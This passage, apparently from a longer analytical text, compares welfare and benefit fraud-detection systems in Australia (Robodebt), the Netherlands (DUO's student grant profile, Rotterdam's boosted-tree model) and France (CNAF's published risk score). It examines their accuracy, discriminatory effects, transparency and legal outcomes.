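On averaged earnings, her payment would fall by half of A$900, or A$450, each fortnight, leaving her only A$50. Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging moves A$13,000 of wages from the months when she worked into the months when she didn't.

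In general, where *B*(*x*) is the benefit due to someone who earns *x* in a fortnight,

calculated debt = sum over the fortnights on benefit of [*B*(declared earnings) − *B*(annual earnings ÷ 26)]

The result is reliable for someone with steady earnings all year, but for others it can also be too low. If another woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight only while she was on the benefit, and declared none of it, she would owe A$5,850. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the formula would give a debt of only 13 × A$200 = A$2,600. Averaging is least suitable for people without regular full-time work, who make up a large share of benefit recipients. Students have a further problem, according to Austaxpolicy, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

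The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In August 2022 the government appointed the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a formal public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. In the preface to the final report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that averaging without other evidence was "patently unreliable". The commission concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

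The government had settled a first class action in November 2020 by agreeing to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. After the Royal Commission's findings, the claimants' lawyers challenged that settlement as unfair. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Legal and administrative costs could bring the new settlement to A$548.5 million, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). The Federal Court approved it in June 2026.

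### Three criteria from a Dutch workshop

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a grant that is about €200 a month larger. From 2012 to June 2023, the student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to find students who only pretended to have moved out. The profile added up points for three characteristics, and students scored higher if they were younger, were in vocational rather than university education, or lived closer to their parents. This was a scorecard like the one for Anna K., except that officials had chosen the points themselves instead of deriving them from data.

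DUO's staff then examined the files of students with high scores and decided whom to visit. They normally left out students in student houses, married students and students with children. Outside inspectors visited the selected students and looked at their rooms and belongings. DUO then decided whether to reclaim money and impose a fine.

The consulting firm PwC investigated the process for the education ministry. According to its report, *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), the profile came out of a workshop with several government bodies. DUO narrowed it down to the characteristics it had data on, investigators tested it on about 80 addresses, and the designers then considered whether it seemed logical. PwC found no formal validation by experts inside or outside the agency, and no analysis showing why the three characteristics should indicate misuse.

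#### The hit rate and the random samples

DUO's figures looked impressive. Inspectors visited about 22,000 students from 2012 to 2023, and about 10,000 of them had to repay money or pay a fine, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). That is a hit rate of about 45%. For 2017 alone, PwC gives about 40%. (PwC's summary also states that 69% of the selected students had not misused the grant, which would mean a hit rate of 31%. But in the detailed analysis, 69% is the share of honest students in the desk review whom staff still selected for a visit.)

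DUO also checked random samples totalling 615 students in 2014 and 2017. Going by PwC's percentages, these checks found about 19 cases of misuse, or 3%. The true number may be higher, because students cleared in the desk review received no visit. Still, the regular checks seemed to find misuse more than ten times as often as random checks. Staff told PwC that the samples had strengthened their belief in the system.

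Apparently nobody at DUO had used the same samples to check whether the profile worked. When PwC applied it to the 615 students, the profile labelled 26% of those who had misused the grant as high-risk, and also 24% of the honest students. Random selection would have done almost as well. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 19 misusers, but they give no sign that the profile worked.

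A hit rate of 45% is hard to reconcile with a useless profile. Misuse may really have been common among students with the very highest scores, since the first step removed 98% of students in 2017. Inspectors may also have found what they expected. PwC warns that manual selection can confirm the assumptions behind it, and the minutes of a 2013 DUO team meeting mention "a certain bias" in the inspectors' reports. Students also won one in four of the cases that went to court, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*. The available data can't show how much each explanation contributed.

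#### Whom the inspectors visited

The three characteristics do not include ethnicity. But students whose parents have a Turkish or Moroccan background tend to live closer to their parents after moving out, and vocational colleges have more students with a migration background than universities do. The exemption for student houses also favored people without a migration background, who are overrepresented there.

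PwC had no data on individual students' origins, so it compared neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents have a migration background with all others. It divided the selection rate in the other neighbourhoods by the rate in the high-migration ones. Following a rule of thumb from American employment law, it treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of a disproportionate effect. In the random samples, the profile passed with a ratio of 91%, but the desk review failed. Of the students they reviewed, staff selected 65% of those from the other neighbourhoods and 86% of those from the high-migration ones, a ratio of 75%. The pattern was much the same in the regular checks, although the profile also failed the test in some years.

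Neighbourhood is only a rough proxy for origin. In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands gave DUO and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines such systems, grouped data on the students' actual backgrounds. These showed a larger disparity than the neighbourhood data had. Staff had selected students with a migration background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students, and even among students with low risk scores the ratio was 1.8, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Statistics Netherlands cautioned that this did not prove staff were prejudiced, because the work instructions could also produce such a difference. The random samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common in one group than another.

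Algorithm Audit also tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on students' origin. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly splits students into clusters and looks for the cluster with the most high-risk labels. The method picked out vocational students who lived close to their parents. A person would still have had to recognise that many of these students had a non-European background, but the result could have given DUO a reason to investigate.

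The government apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination, which in European law means a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. That November it decided to reverse every repayment and fine that resulted from the risk-based checks, because DUO had obtained the evidence unlawfully. Under a further scheme announced in April 2026, students whom DUO penalised are to be offered €2,000 plus interest, and students who only had a visit €500. The ministry expects this to cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. It accepts that some of the money will go to people who had misused the grant.

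### Who could read the rules

All three rules were simple enough for a layperson to criticise, but that helped only those who knew them.

| System | Who outside the agency knew the rule | Early warning | End of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Apparently nobody | Appeals backlog, by April 2015 | August 2015 |
| Robodebt | Some recipients and experts, who had to work it out | 2016 | November 2019 |
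| DUO profile | Members of parliament | February 2010, during the pilot | June 2023 |

In Michigan, people struggled even to find out what the agency had accused them of. State auditors found that its notices in 2014 were so inadequate that people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges upheld the finding of fraud in only 8% of appeals. People who appeal are not a random sample, but the state's later review produced nearly the same figure.

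Readers can quickly spot the mistake in averaging, and outsiders did. Wilkie (2023), in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, describes raising the alarm as a member of parliament in 2016, after frightened constituents came forward. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about averaging in 2017 but found it hard to believe that the government was doing it, which suggests that the method was far from obvious to outsiders. A notice can help only if it discloses the averaging. "You earned A$26,000 last year and owe A$5,850" gives the woman in the example nothing to correct, because the A$26,000 is right. She needs to be told that the agency assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which she could disprove with a payslip and a dismissal letter.

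Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, but it continued for almost three more years. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the agency kept using it.

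The Dutch criteria were the most open of the three. In its response to PwC, the Dutch Ministry of Education pointed out that ministers had described them in letters to parliament. The criteria stayed the same for more than a decade. Students learned less about them, and government auditors found that DUO had not documented how the profile worked, which left students unable to use their right to object to profiling. Judges rejected court challenges to the selection criteria in 2013 and 2014.

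In February 2010, during the pilot, officials noted that the selection consisted mainly of vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. A handover document of June 2010 listed this as a risk, but the version that circulated three weeks later no longer did. The minister's reports to parliament never mentioned it.

Journalists exposed the problem in June 2023 by asking lawyers about their clients. In 97% of the court cases, the student had a migration background, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2023). Nobody could have seen this from the profile without already knowing where students of different backgrounds live. Because the profile was simple, auditors could later rerun it on old data and test each criterion separately. DUO's own investigation then found that the statistical link between type of education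 and misuse was too weak to justify using type of education as a criterion.

### Were the rules to blame?

A defender of rule-based systems can argue that these failures happened because the agencies let software make decisions, didn't test their assumptions, and ignored or obstructed appeals, not because the rules were written down. A black box would have done at least as much damage under those conditions. Some rules are also what an agency needs. Auditors later found that Michigan had made more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. Comparing claims with registers of deaths and prisoners requires no statistical model, and an official can confirm a match before stopping the money.

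For Michigan, this reply is largely convincing. If MiDAS had sent its mismatches to investigators, along with a letter like Anna K.'s, most of the people it falsely accused could have received questions instead. But involving staff wasn't enough by itself, since the state also reversed nearly half of the reviewed findings that involved staff.

At DUO, people chose the visits, judged the inspectors' reports and imposed the fines, so automatic decisions can't be the explanation. The written profile was the most transparent part of the process, but PwC traced most of the skew to the desk review and could not reconstruct how staff had made their choices.

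The reply is least convincing for Robodebt, because the rule itself was wrong. A clerk who averaged the woman's income by hand would also have arrived at A$5,850. A lack of successful appeals was not the problem either. An inexpensive test would have caught the error. Officials could have taken a hundred former recipients with complete payslips, calculated their debts from both the averaged income and the payslips, and compared the results.

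Hand-written rules make it easier to skip that test. Developers need the results of past checks to build a learned model, and they normally test its predictions on some of them, whereas a rule can go into operation without any data. If the rule sounds sensible, nobody may see a need to collect any. DUO's random samples would have allowed a proper test as early as 2014, but staff used them to estimate the extent of misuse and were reassured by the result.

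A model trained on DUO's records could also have accused the wrong people, because it would have reproduced any bias in the inspectors' findings and in the choice of whom to visit. (Rotterdam tried an opaque learned model for welfare checks, and Amsterdam tried a readable one.) After the scandal broke, DUO selected students at random instead. That gives everyone the same chance of a visit, but if about 3% misuse the grant, about 97 of every 100 visits will be to honest students.

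## France: a published risk score with a reason for every variable

France's family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), derived the criteria for its risk score from the results of thousands of random checks, whereas Dutch officials chose DUO's three criteria in a workshop and never properly tested them. In January 2026 CNAF published the variables and their weights, with written comments on why each variable matters.

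The fund and its 101 local offices pay family allowances, housing aid, a minimum income called RSA and an in-work benefit (the *prime d'activité*) to 13.8 million households. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, puts the total at about €96.5 billion for 2025. Most payments depend on what households declare about their income, work and family, and the rules are complicated, so mistakes are common. The fund's model, known by its French initials DMDE, gives every household a new score each month, which staff use to help choose whom to check.

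### A model trained on random checks

The fund chose logistic regression, the method behind Anna K.'s scorecard, because people can read and understand the result, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). The fund also keeps the weights fixed for several years, so the checks the model triggers can't feed back into it and reinforce its errors.

The training data are unusually good. Each year the fund's staff check 6,000 randomly selected households, and the model uses two of these samples, or 12,000 files. Random selection avoids the problem of selective labels, because suspicion plays no part in which households are checked. When the national audit office certifies the fund's accounts, it also examines whether the samples are representative. The training data cost the fund little extra, since it already needs the samples to estimate its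 errors.

The model predicts whether a household has received an overpayment of at least €600 in total over at least six months. Staff found such an overpayment in 18% of the files. The definition does not depend on intent, so the model predicts costly errors rather than fraud. The fund leaves out underpayments because households and local offices correct most of them without a check. After two years, about 10% of underpayments remain uncorrected, compared with 60% of overpayments.

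One drawback of a random sample is its small size. If 18% of 12,000 files contain such an overpayment, the model has only about 2,160 to learn from, and some categories in the sample are very small. For example, about 1% of the households, or 120, had recently started or stopped self-employment. The fund gives a weight for this variable but no margin of error. La Quadrature du Net (2022), a French digital rights group, had asked for such margins when it requested the details of earlier models.

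### Which facts count

The score combines two models because the fund changed its forms. Since March 2025, households on RSA or the in-work benefit have received income declarations already filled in with data from employers and other agencies, which should prevent many errors. The first model has 17 variables and covers the months before the change, while the second has 11 and covers the months after it. Checks normally go back 24 months, so a score calculated at the start of July 2026 weights the first model by 8 months and the second by 16. The first model will drop out in March 2027.

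The fund kept a sensitive variable only if benefit law could explain its connection with overpayments. It therefore excluded sex and address but kept children's ages, because entitlements depend on them. Nationality could have qualified too, since the law sets special conditions for foreigners, but the fund removed it as too sensitive. The fund initially allowed disability benefits, but they added nothing statistically. It also excluded past checks and disputes, as well as most data on behaviour, such as how often people phone or log in.

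The previous model, in use from late 2019 until the end of 2025, had about 40 variables. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* lists them in a table, with no comments to explain them. Single parents had 1.7 times the odds of couples with children, and non-EU nationals had 1.6 times the odds of French citizens. Returned mail raised the score. A legal dispute in the past year multiplied the odds by 3.3, more than anything else in the table. Two variables described the area where people lived.

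The new system still takes one kind of behaviour into account. The second model multiplies a household's odds by 2.9 if the household has lowered its pre-filled income in at least two declarations, by more than €150 a month on average, and the unit that verifies corrections hasn't looked at the changes. The files in the training sample date from before the reform, so none of those households had seen a pre-filled form. The fund apparently estimated the effect from gaps between the incomes they had declared and payroll data. That estimate may not carry over to the new system, because people who forgot a payslip in 2022 are not necessarily like people who correct a wrong pre-filled figure in 2026.

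CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the minutes of an October ethics committee meeting, records the fund's view that such corrections are rare and mostly mistaken. The fund also conceded that payroll data can be late or wrong. A household that corrects such an error may therefore raise its own score.

### One household's score

Claire Morel, an invented claimant, works for a low wage. Her partner has no job, and their 20-year-old son lives at home and works part-time. They receive €600 a month in benefits, including €280 of in-work benefit. In the first model, four facts raise their score:

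| Fact | Odds ratio | The fund's comment, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | The household may have forgotten to report that the partner has found work |
| Benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | With larger payments, an error reaches the €600 threshold more easily |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | The declarations are frequent and complex, and a larger benefit means larger errors |
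| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | The child may earn too much to count as a dependant, and age limits are close |
| **All four together** | **7.9** | |

An odds ratio is the factor by which a fact multiplies the odds when the other variables stay the same. The fund's table leaves out the intercept, which sets the starting odds for a household without any of the listed risk factors, so the starting risk here is an assumption. If it is 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and the four facts change them as follows:

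new odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × 1.3 × 1.5 × 2.7 × 1.5 ≈ 0.42

risk = 0.42 / (1 + 0.42) ≈ 29%

The complete score would be higher. Anyone on the in-work benefit fills in quarterly declarations, which include a question about child support. The first model multiplies the odds by 1.9 whether the household answers yes or no. Only households that are never asked avoid the increase, so the variable probably just identifies people who fill in these declarations. With this factor, the Morels' risk rises to 44%.

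The fund's reading note for the 2018 table can mislead readers who try this calculation, because it describes an odds ratio as a multiplier of the probability instead of the odds. Multiplying the probability would put the Morels' risk at 39% with the first four factors and 75% with all five, instead of 29% and 44%.

### What the comments explain

The Morels can learn from the comments that their son counts as a dependant only if he earns no more than 55% of the minimum wage, so they could check his payslips and report a change before anyone asks. They don't need a post-hoc method to find out which facts raised their score, because the score is calculated directly from the odds ratios.

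However, the comments describe where households in general make mistakes. Rule E-07 showed Anna K. a conflict between two figures in her own file, and she could dispute either one. The Morels have nothing to dispute, since it is true that the partner has no job and the son is 20. At a risk of 29%, about seven in ten households like theirs have no large overpayment.

The comment on the amount of benefits concerns how the target is defined. Two equally careful families can have different scores because one receives more money, so the same percentage error costs the fund more. That may be a good reason to check the family with higher benefits first, but it is not evidence that the family did anything wrong.

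Some comments also go further than the data support. The first model multiplies the odds by 1.8 for students who notify the fund that they are keeping their student housing over the summer. The comment describes a student who does this, moves out anyway and keeps receiving housing aid. But only 17% of files with such a notice contained a large overpayment, compared with 18% of the others. The odds ratio can still be above 1 because it compares the students with households that are similar in other respects. Conversely, families that receive more than €525 a month in family allowances have an odds ratio of 0.8, although 29% of them had a large overpayment.

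The fund told its ethics committee in October 2025 that it was still analysing what causes overpayments. Its comments on the variables are therefore closer to Clancey's design rationales than to proof. The comment on the child-support question restates the numbers and contains no reason.

### What the checks find

The score prompts only a small part of the fund's checks. In 2024, 92% of its 31.5 million checks were automatic corrections based on data from other bodies, such as the employment agency. Staff carried out the rest, mostly by asking for documents. The 2018 model led to 166,000 checks, about one for every 83 households. These made up less than 5% of the document checks but 46% of the in-person checks, in which a sworn inspector visits people at home or interviews them at an office.

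CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) gives the newest results by method:

| Method, 2025 | Checks | Overpayments found (€ million) | Underpayments found (€ million) | Average correction per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic data matching | 27,500,649 | 243 | 200 | €16 |
| Document check | 1,614,613 | 607 | 152 | €470 |
| In-person check | 83,196 | 420 | 57 | €5,730 |

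Automatic matching corrects payments in both directions, with 45% of the money going to households. In-person checks yield far more per case, partly because inspectors look deeper and partly because they start with more suspicious files. The table doesn't separate cases found through the score from those found in other ways, so it doesn't show how much the score contributes.

Staff classed 7% of the checks selected by the 2018 model as fraud, and these cases made up 26% of the frauds the fund detected in 2024. The fund found about 49,000 frauds that year, so staff must have found fraud in only about 1.5% of their other checks. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because a much larger share of its checks took place in person.

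The model predicts overpayments of at least €600 over six months, and the 7% is also not its hit rate for those. To show that rate, the fund would have to publish how many of the 166,000 checks found such an overpayment. It plans to track this figure for the new model and compare it with the results of two simpler methods: selecting households at random, and starting with those that received the most money over six months. Its review of 2025, published in April 2026, doesn't include the comparison.

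In the published table, 18% of randomly selected files had a large overpayment. The share was 33% among households receiving more than €1,400 a month and 42% among those receiving more than €250 a month of in-work benefit. An official could therefore reach a hit rate of about 42% with a single written condition. That group is 7% of all households, many more than the fund checks with its score. Using seventeen variables is worth the trouble only if the share with large overpayments is clearly above 42% among the households at the very top of the list.

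In tests between April and July 2025, the new model outperformed the old one on both hit rate and average overpayment, but the committee's minutes give no figures. The minutes of the October meeting and of a November working group mention no test of a more complex model, so it is unknown whether the fund gave up any accuracy by choosing a readable one. With only about 2,160 large overpayments to train on, boosted trees might not have been much more accurate.

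### Single parents and people on low incomes

The strongest criticism of the score is that single parents are overrepresented among the highest scores. According to CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), they accounted for 43% of the top 5% of scores and 49% of the top 1% under the 2018 model, but make up only 27% of households with a large overpayment. Going by the fund's other figures, they make up about 16% of all households.

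The new models no longer contain a variable for single parenthood. Almost all single parents fall into a broad reference category with an odds ratio of 1. Yet they still make up 43% of the top 5% in the first model and 40% in the second. Other variables, such as the type and amount of benefits, evidently identify many of the same people.

The fund replies that single parents are overpaid more often. Staff found a large overpayment in 31% of single parents' files, against 18% overall, and the fund attributes this to the complexity of the benefits they receive. It adds that the variables follow the rules of the benefits and don't target social groups. The higher rate of overpayment is a good reason to check single parents more often than others, but it doesn't by itself explain why they make up over 40% of the top scores when they account for 27% of the large overpayments.

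Much of the gap arises because the fund checks only the households at the top of the ranking. Those households tend to have several risk factors at once, which is more common among single parents. A moderate difference in average risk can therefore become a large difference among the few households checked. The working group expected single parents to make up about half of the households checked if the fund checked the top 1%, but 40 to 43% if it checked the top 5%. The fund does expect to make more checks with the score, because pre-filled forms will free staff from other work.

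A related objection is that the score targets the poor. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) lists low income, unemployment, the minimum income (RSA) and disability benefits among the factors that raise the score. The published tables mostly support this for income and RSA. In the first new model, a household earning at least twice the minimum wage has half the odds of a household with no income, and receiving RSA raises the odds by 20% to 80%. The evidence on disability benefits is mixed. The 2018 model halved the odds for the largest group of recipients but raised them for some smaller groups, and the new models don't use these benefits.

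The fund accepts that the model selects people on low incomes more often than the better-off. It considers this unavoidable because the benefits most prone to error are means-tested. But it says the very poorest are not the main target. Staff found large overpayments in 15% of files with no income and in 26% of those with earnings below 40% of the minimum wage, since people with no income have less to get wrong. The fund says it would check households with no income more often if it selected files at random or started with the largest payments.

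### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the fund's refusal to abandon the score. La Quadrature du Net is the lead claimant in the case (no. 498440). Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, including digital rights groups from other European countries.

French law prohibits discrimination on grounds that include family situation, sex and economic vulnerability, but it allows differences in treatment that are necessary and appropriate for a legitimate aim. The fund argues in court that it can't calculate benefits without facts such as income and household make-up. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 30 January 2026, the claimants answer that using a fact to work out an entitlement is different from using it to decide whom to check. They have a point,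 because needing the data to calculate benefits doesn't by itself justify ranking people by them. The random samples give the fund a better defence, since they show where overpayments occur.

The claimants also rely on an internal study of the highest scores among all recipients in 2024. They report that single mothers and households with a non-EU national were over-represented among those scores, even in the new models, which use neither sex nor nationality. The fund disputes that the study is reliable or significant. The claimants reply that the fund's own statisticians produced it and that it covers all recipients. The study measures high scores rather than actual checks, but the two overlap heavily because staff work through a list in order of score.

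This list is central to another dispute, over who makes the decision. The fund says its staff do, since they also consider other information and plan their routes. Under the 2018 model, 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more went unchecked for twelve months. Some of those households may have been protected by the minimum interval between checks, which was 12 or 18 months at the time. According to the working group's minutes, staff check nearly all of the top 1%. The claimants conclude that the score itself is an automated decision, citing the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

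Critics have also objected to the fund's secrecy. In 2023 it released parts of older versions, but not the one then in use. It published the new model on 15 January 2026. Five days later, according to the claimants, it was still defending the secrecy of the 2018 model in court. It has since put that model's variables and odds ratios on its website too. Publication does little to help cheats, because people cannot change their child's age and few would give up a benefit to lower a score. The variable for corrected incomes is an exception, because a dishonest household could keep its corrections below €150 a month.

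Solidaires, a union federation that supports the claimants, welcomed the publication but said transparency alone was not enough. The case was still pending in January 2026, when the written phase was due to close, and the parties expected a hearing in the spring. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe.

### Selecting households by lot

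If the court bans the score, the fund could select households at random, as DUO did. Single parents would then face about 16% of the checks. According to the working group's minutes, the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, has called on states since 2017 to give up models like the fund's. The minutes also describe random selection as the only way to keep people's economic situation from affecting who is checked.

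Selecting households at random would treat them equally but uncover fewer overpayments. At the rate in the random samples, 166,000 checks would uncover about 30,000 large overpayments, while 136,000 households would go through a check that found none. If the score had a hit rate of 50%, the same number of checks would uncover 83,000. That rate is an assumption, and nobody can calculate the actual difference until the fund publishes the real figure.

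The fund also warned its ethics committee that without a score, staff might choose cases by their own criteria, which could be biased. DUO's desk review shows that this risk is real. That is a reason not to let staff choose cases, but a lottery would also take the choice away from them.

The fund could also combine the two methods by selecting most households by score and the rest at random. Every household would then have some chance of being checked, and the fund would get more than the present 6,000 unbiased training files a year. Checking households further down the list would also spread the burden, but would lower the hit rate.

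One committee member suggested comparing targeted checks with a campaign to prevent overpayments. The pre-filled declarations already serve that purpose. A year after their nationwide introduction, households were accepting 96% of them without asking for a change.

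## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: an opaque model and a readable one for the same benefit

Rotterdam and Amsterdam each trained, and eventually abandoned, a model to help decide whose *bijstand* to check. *Bijstand* is the Dutch welfare benefit of last resort, for people who can work but have no job and no remaining unemployment insurance. The French fund had trained its score on random samples, but these cities used their own past investigations, many of which had started for a specific reason rather than by random selection. Rotterdam's model put 315 facts about each person through 500 decision trees. Amsterdam's used 15 facts and a method that shows exactly how much each one adds to the score.

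### How 500 trees produce one score

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive the benefit. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model in 2017, and the city took over its development a year later. The model ranked all recipients by risk, and each year the city invited roughly the top 1,000 to an interview to check whether their benefit was still correct. The city chose other recipients at random or by theme, such as all men in one postcode area. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model accounted for 22% of the investigations in 2019.

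Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the version of the model that the city used in 2020 and 2021. The inputs included age, sex, district, the length of the current or last relationship, and the number of days with financial problems. Another 54 were caseworkers' personal judgements, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of WIRED's article on the investigation. The software handled some of these crudely. For example, it turned a comment field into 1 if the caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

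The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half had broken a rule, whether deliberately or by mistake. Boosting starts with the same guess for everyone, here about 50%, which is too low for the people who broke a rule and too high for the others. The algorithm then grows a small tree that uses up to nine yes-or-no questions to sort people into groups with similar errors, and slightly corrects the guess for each group. It recalculates the errors and repeats the process until it has 500 trees.

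To score a new person, the software sends the file through every tree and adds up the corrections *v*:

*S* = *v*₀ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₅₀₀

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*S*))

Here *v*₀ is the starting guess, and the second line turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1 in the usual way. The website *rotterdam risk scores*, which lets visitors run the real model, shows one tree that adds 0.0066 for a person who, among other things, had a first child before the age of 17.5 and has lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days. This tree would raise a score of 0.5 to about 0.502. The final score combines 500 such contributions.

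### Why nobody could give a short reason

On Anna K.'s scorecard, a new bank account added 8 points for everybody. In Rotterdam's trees, a fact has no fixed value because its effect depends on the other facts about the person that the same tree uses. For instance, a tree might split people by sex, then use information about children to score women and language skills to score men. Being a man can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

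The website can also print the conditions behind a score. For one set of answers with a score of 0.6661, the list contains more than 150 conditions, including an age between 47.5 and 64.5, more than 11 outgoing e-mails and more than 25 outgoing phone calls. None of these is a reason for suspicion. The full list doesn't show how much each condition mattered, and shortening it would require a method such as SHAP to estimate which conditions to keep.

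Algorithm Audit, the non-profit that later examined DUO's profile, asked a committee of five to assess the Rotterdam model. The committee's report, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), compares two ways of telling people why the city had selected them. With a simple profile, the letter could state that the person's age was between A and B and that they had housing type C. With boosted trees, it would have to state that X out of N trees had selected them for their age and Y out of N for their housing. The committee thought the second explanation was too complicated to help anyone who wanted to object. That explanation also oversimplifies the model, because each tree adds a number to a total instead of voting for or against a person.

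In practice, people rarely reached the point of asking for a reason. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded in its 2021 report *gekleurde technologie* that residents could not see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation.

### Changing one fact at a time

The journalists could not understand the model by reading its decision trees, so they ran experiments on it. Getting the material took them nearly two years. Rotterdam refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the source code of a file of charts. The city handed over the model after months of negotiation.

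In one experiment, the journalists started with the file of a typical 30-year-old man and changed it step by step until it described "Sara", a single mother with money problems. The ranking ran from 1 to 30,000, and people above 27,000 were likely to face an investigation.

| Change to the file | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Typical man of 30 | | 16,815 |
| Woman instead of man | 4,542 | 21,357 |
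| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

The ranks are approximate because the journalists had only the average and spread of the real scores and simulated the rest. The size of each step also depends on the order of the changes. If Sara's money problems had come first, they might have moved her by more or fewer than 1,959 places. For this reason, SHAP averages over all possible orders.

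The journalists also tested whole groups. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. The model placed the women in the top tenth 1.25 times as often as the men. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made a high score 2.2 times as likely. The model did not use ethnic origin directly, but language is a strong proxy for it.

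The method also separates the effect of one fact from the effects of others that tend to accompany it. Parents were overrepresented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7. But when the journalists gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other facts that are more common among parents.

Age had by far the strongest influence, and younger people scored higher. This pattern rested on very little evidence, because the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

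These experiments show how the model worked, but not whether its predictions were accurate. The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists couldn't check whether women or people with poor Dutch had broken the rules more often. Some of the altered files also describe unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a small child.

### Hits compared with a lottery

Rotterdam's interview was the same however the city had selected a person, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter from the city's executive to the council. Officials were therefore well placed to test whether the model worked by comparing its results with those of the lottery and the themed checks. But Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that the city had no guidelines for evaluating algorithms and did not assess whether they did better than traditional methods.

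According to one comparison in internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks found a broken rule in about 21% of cases. If "accurate" refers to the hit rate, the model's would be about 32%, so 1,000 invitations would uncover 315 cases instead of 210, and the other 685 people would be called in although they had broken no rule. Lighthouse Reports showed experts the model's ROC curve, the graph from which the AUC is calculated. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist, called the model "essentially random guessing". Both assessments can be true, because a model with a poor AUC can still have a better hit rate than random selection among the people it ranks highest.

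Selective labels are a likely cause of the weak result. Many investigations began with an anonymous tip or a themed check, which is presumably why half of the people investigated had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks. Training only on the random checks, as in France, would have been better, though there may have been too few of them.

### What explanations could have fixed

Buszydlik and colleagues asked how much explanation methods could have helped in Rotterdam, generously assuming that the explanations were accurate and easy to understand. They identified five weak points in the system: the data were poor, officials couldn't interpret the scores, residents weren't told about the model, complaining was difficult, and the city repeatedly investigated people it had already cleared. Explanations could reasonably have eased only two of these problems, interpreting the scores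 and complaining.

Even there, the practical results were discouraging. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the file that would have led to a different result, such as "you would not have been selected if you had kept your last two appointments". The researchers found that one established method for producing such explanations generated some that changed up to 70 facts at once.

The other three problems needed ordinary administrative remedies. For example, to stop the model from selecting the same people repeatedly, officials could check when each person was last investigated before sending an invitation. Because the city declined an interview, the study relies on published documents and may miss some of what happened in practice. But its argument about cleared residents doesn't depend on inside knowledge. A model that selected someone once will probably select them again if their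 circumstances stay the same, and an explanation won't prevent that.

Rotterdam stopped using the model around the end of 2021. The city had changed the selection of variables four times and still found bias. It worked on a successor until 2023, but could not rule out that the new model would use information related to people's origin.

### Amsterdam: one curve per feature

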